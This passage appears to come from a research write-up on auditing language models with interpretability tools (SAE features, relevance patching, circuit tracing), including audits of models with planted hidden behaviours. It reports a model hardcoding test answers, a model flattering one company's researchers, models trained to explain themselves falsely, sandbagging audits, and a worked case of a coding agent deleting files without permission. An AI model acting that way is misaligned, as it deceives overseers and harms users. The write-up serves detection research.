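| Varied document openings | 15 |

The agent sometimes failed to follow up on a useful feature. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same features.

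The way the tool selected features may also have limited it. The agent saw only features that were active on 50 generic prompts, and a behavior that appears in one narrow context may leave no sign there. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped to find this behavior, but a tool that made the model write the user's messages found it in 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

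### Representing a fact and using it

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested something closer to single-input explanation. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. They trained some to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. A language model then saw ten of a small model's decisions and one tool's results on those ten inputs, and predicted the small model's other decisions.

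| Information added to the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation trained | Accuracy, truthful explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. In the other two cases, relevance patching, the attribution method that Li and Subramani also used, improved results modestly, by about 4 or 5 points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

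To find out why, Zhong and colleagues looked at the score each tool gave to each fact. After controlling for which fact it was and what value it had, whether the fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for an additional 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, compared with about 2% for scores based on SAE activations. This suggests that these SAE features mostly detected what was in the input, while the attributions identified what caused the model's output.

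SAE features also had a disadvantage in both sets of audits. The researchers used public SAEs that had been made for the original models before the hidden behavior was planted, so the SAEs may have had no feature for it.

Karvonen and colleagues collected surprising responses to real users' prompts instead of planting behavior, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts, as in the randomNum example. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then saw a transcript and one proposed edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. Access to SAE features, a verbalizer or an activation oracle didn't improve its predictions, or those of models from two other companies in the same test.

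The tools usually picked up both the concept in the edit and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the verbalizer's output explicitly linked cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers didn't allow ablation or steering, because these come too close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast, so their result is evidence against inferring causes from activations alone, but not against tracing followed by intervention.

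### How far the audit results generalize

The outcome of an audit depends heavily on how researchers planted the behavior. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behavior from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from demonstrations and then received stronger training against confessing.

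Some of that difference could arise because certain models show their behavior more often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by training small models with seven methods and adjusting the training until each behavior appeared at a similar rate. Large differences remained in how easily the tools found the behavior. The team left SAEs out of its main results because it found little valid signal from them.

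Planting a behavior can also damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues trained and found that their general chat quality was 86% of the original model's. Retraining them with a different method restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. A tool's failure may therefore partly reflect a damaged model, although the logit lens result isn't evidence that SAE features would have done better.

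Other features of planted behavior make audits too easy. Narrow training often leaves a concept active in contexts where it doesn't belong, and an auditor can look for that concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that something in the prompt usually causes a natural behavior, so nothing looks out of place.

Feature search has therefore helped to find some planted behaviors, but these experiments give no good evidence that it beats simpler methods. One simpler method, from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), trains a model to report its own objectives and needs no access to activations. Blind audits by people are more realistic than automated ones but too small to show whether feature search is better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had only ten models and one team of auditors, and its researchers warn that a method that works once they know the answer might not have worked before they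 knew it.

### Settling a disagreement

When a corpus-wide summary and a single-input explanation conflict, a researcher can work through four steps:

1. Check that both concern the same version of the model, the same kind of input and the same quantity.
2. Intervene on the disputed input.
3. Build matched inputs on which the two accounts predict different results.
4. Rewrite the summary to include the conditions under which it holds.

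The first step can resolve the disagreement by itself. For example, the effects of features changed during the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, so two accounts of different versions of the model could both be right.

Wang and colleagues offer a useful example of the third step. They trained language models to have medical biases, such as favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. To test for each bias, they wrote two sets of cases that differ only in whether the relevant detail is present. The biased answer has to be common when the detail is present and rare when it is absent. If it is common in both sets, the model may give that answer regardless of the detail. As a precaution with edited prompts, Karvonen and colleagues discard any edit that changes several things at once.

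### A worked case

Suppose a company has a coding agent that should delete files only with the user's permission. Its safety team finds that ablating feature P, labeled "permission granted", lowers the deletion rate by 60 percentage points across 2,000 requests. The team concludes that the agent deletes files because users have allowed it to.

The agent then deletes a folder called "tmp_customers" without permission. An attribution graph traces the deletion command mainly to feature T, labeled "temporary files", and doesn't include P.

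The team first compares what the two accounts cover. The summary describes the March version of the agent, but the incident involved the May version. Repeating the study on the May version gives an average drop of 57 points, so the update doesn't explain the conflict. The summary measures the deletion rate, while the graph measures influence on the next token, so the team decides to use the deletion rate for both. Finally, only 20 of the 2,000 requests combine a temporary-sounding folder name with no permission, as the incident did.

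Next, the team replays the incident 100 times from just before the deletion.

| Change | Deletions in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Ablate P | 83 |
| Ablate T | 12 |
| Ablate an unrelated feature that is equally active | 85 |
| Rename the folder "customers" | 6 |

The graph was right about the incident. P was inactive because nobody had given permission, so the difference between 84 and 83 is due to chance. Ablating T had a large effect, and renaming the folder had about the same effect.

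The team then writes 200 new tasks, each in four versions that differ only in the user's permission and the folder's name. It runs every version under three conditions: no ablation, P ablated, and T ablated. The table shows the deletion rates, along with the number of requests of each kind in the original study.

| Permission | Folder name | Requests in original study | No ablation | P ablated | T ablated |
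|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary | 1,300 | 94% | 8% | 93% |
| Yes | Temporary | 100 | 97% | 74% | 92% |
| No | Ordinary | 580 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| No | Temporary | 20 | 71% | 70% | 6% |

Either permission or a temporary-sounding name is usually enough to make the agent delete the folder. When both are present, ablating one feature has a limited effect because the other is usually enough to cause the deletion.

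The table also explains why the original study missed the problem. With its mix of requests, the average effect of ablating P is

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 86 + 100 \times 23 + 580 \times 0 + 20 \times 1}{2{,}000} \approx 57 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation for T gives 1.6 points, so a team that ranked features by their average effect would have little reason to look at T. But at these rates, the 20 requests like the incident would produce about 14 of the 32 deletions without permission.

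Before rewriting the summary, the team looks at the spread behind the 71%. Half of the 200 temporary names begin with "tmp", and the agent deleted 96 of those 100 folders. The other half have "tmp" later in the name, and it deleted 46 of those. The new summary reads:

*In the May version, permission leads to deletion mainly through P. Without permission, the agent deleted 3% of folders with ordinary names. It deleted 96% of folders whose names begin with "tmp" and 46% of those with "tmp" later in the name, mainly because of T.*

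The team can now say that the folder's name caused the incident and that the agent can delete files without permission. It can also say that the agent usually has permission when it deletes something, since it would have permission for about 98% of deletions in the original mix of requests. It can't say that the agent never deletes files without permission, because the incident is a counterexample.

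Retraining the agent wouldn't be enough to establish that last claim. If the retrained agent made no deletions without permission in 600 new tests, its rate of such deletions on similar requests could still be up to 0.5% under the $3/N$ rule. The company could instead put the check in the software that carries out deletions and have it reject any command without a recorded permission. If the agent has no other way to delete files, the guarantee then depends on ordinary code that engineers can inspect rather than on an explanation of the model.
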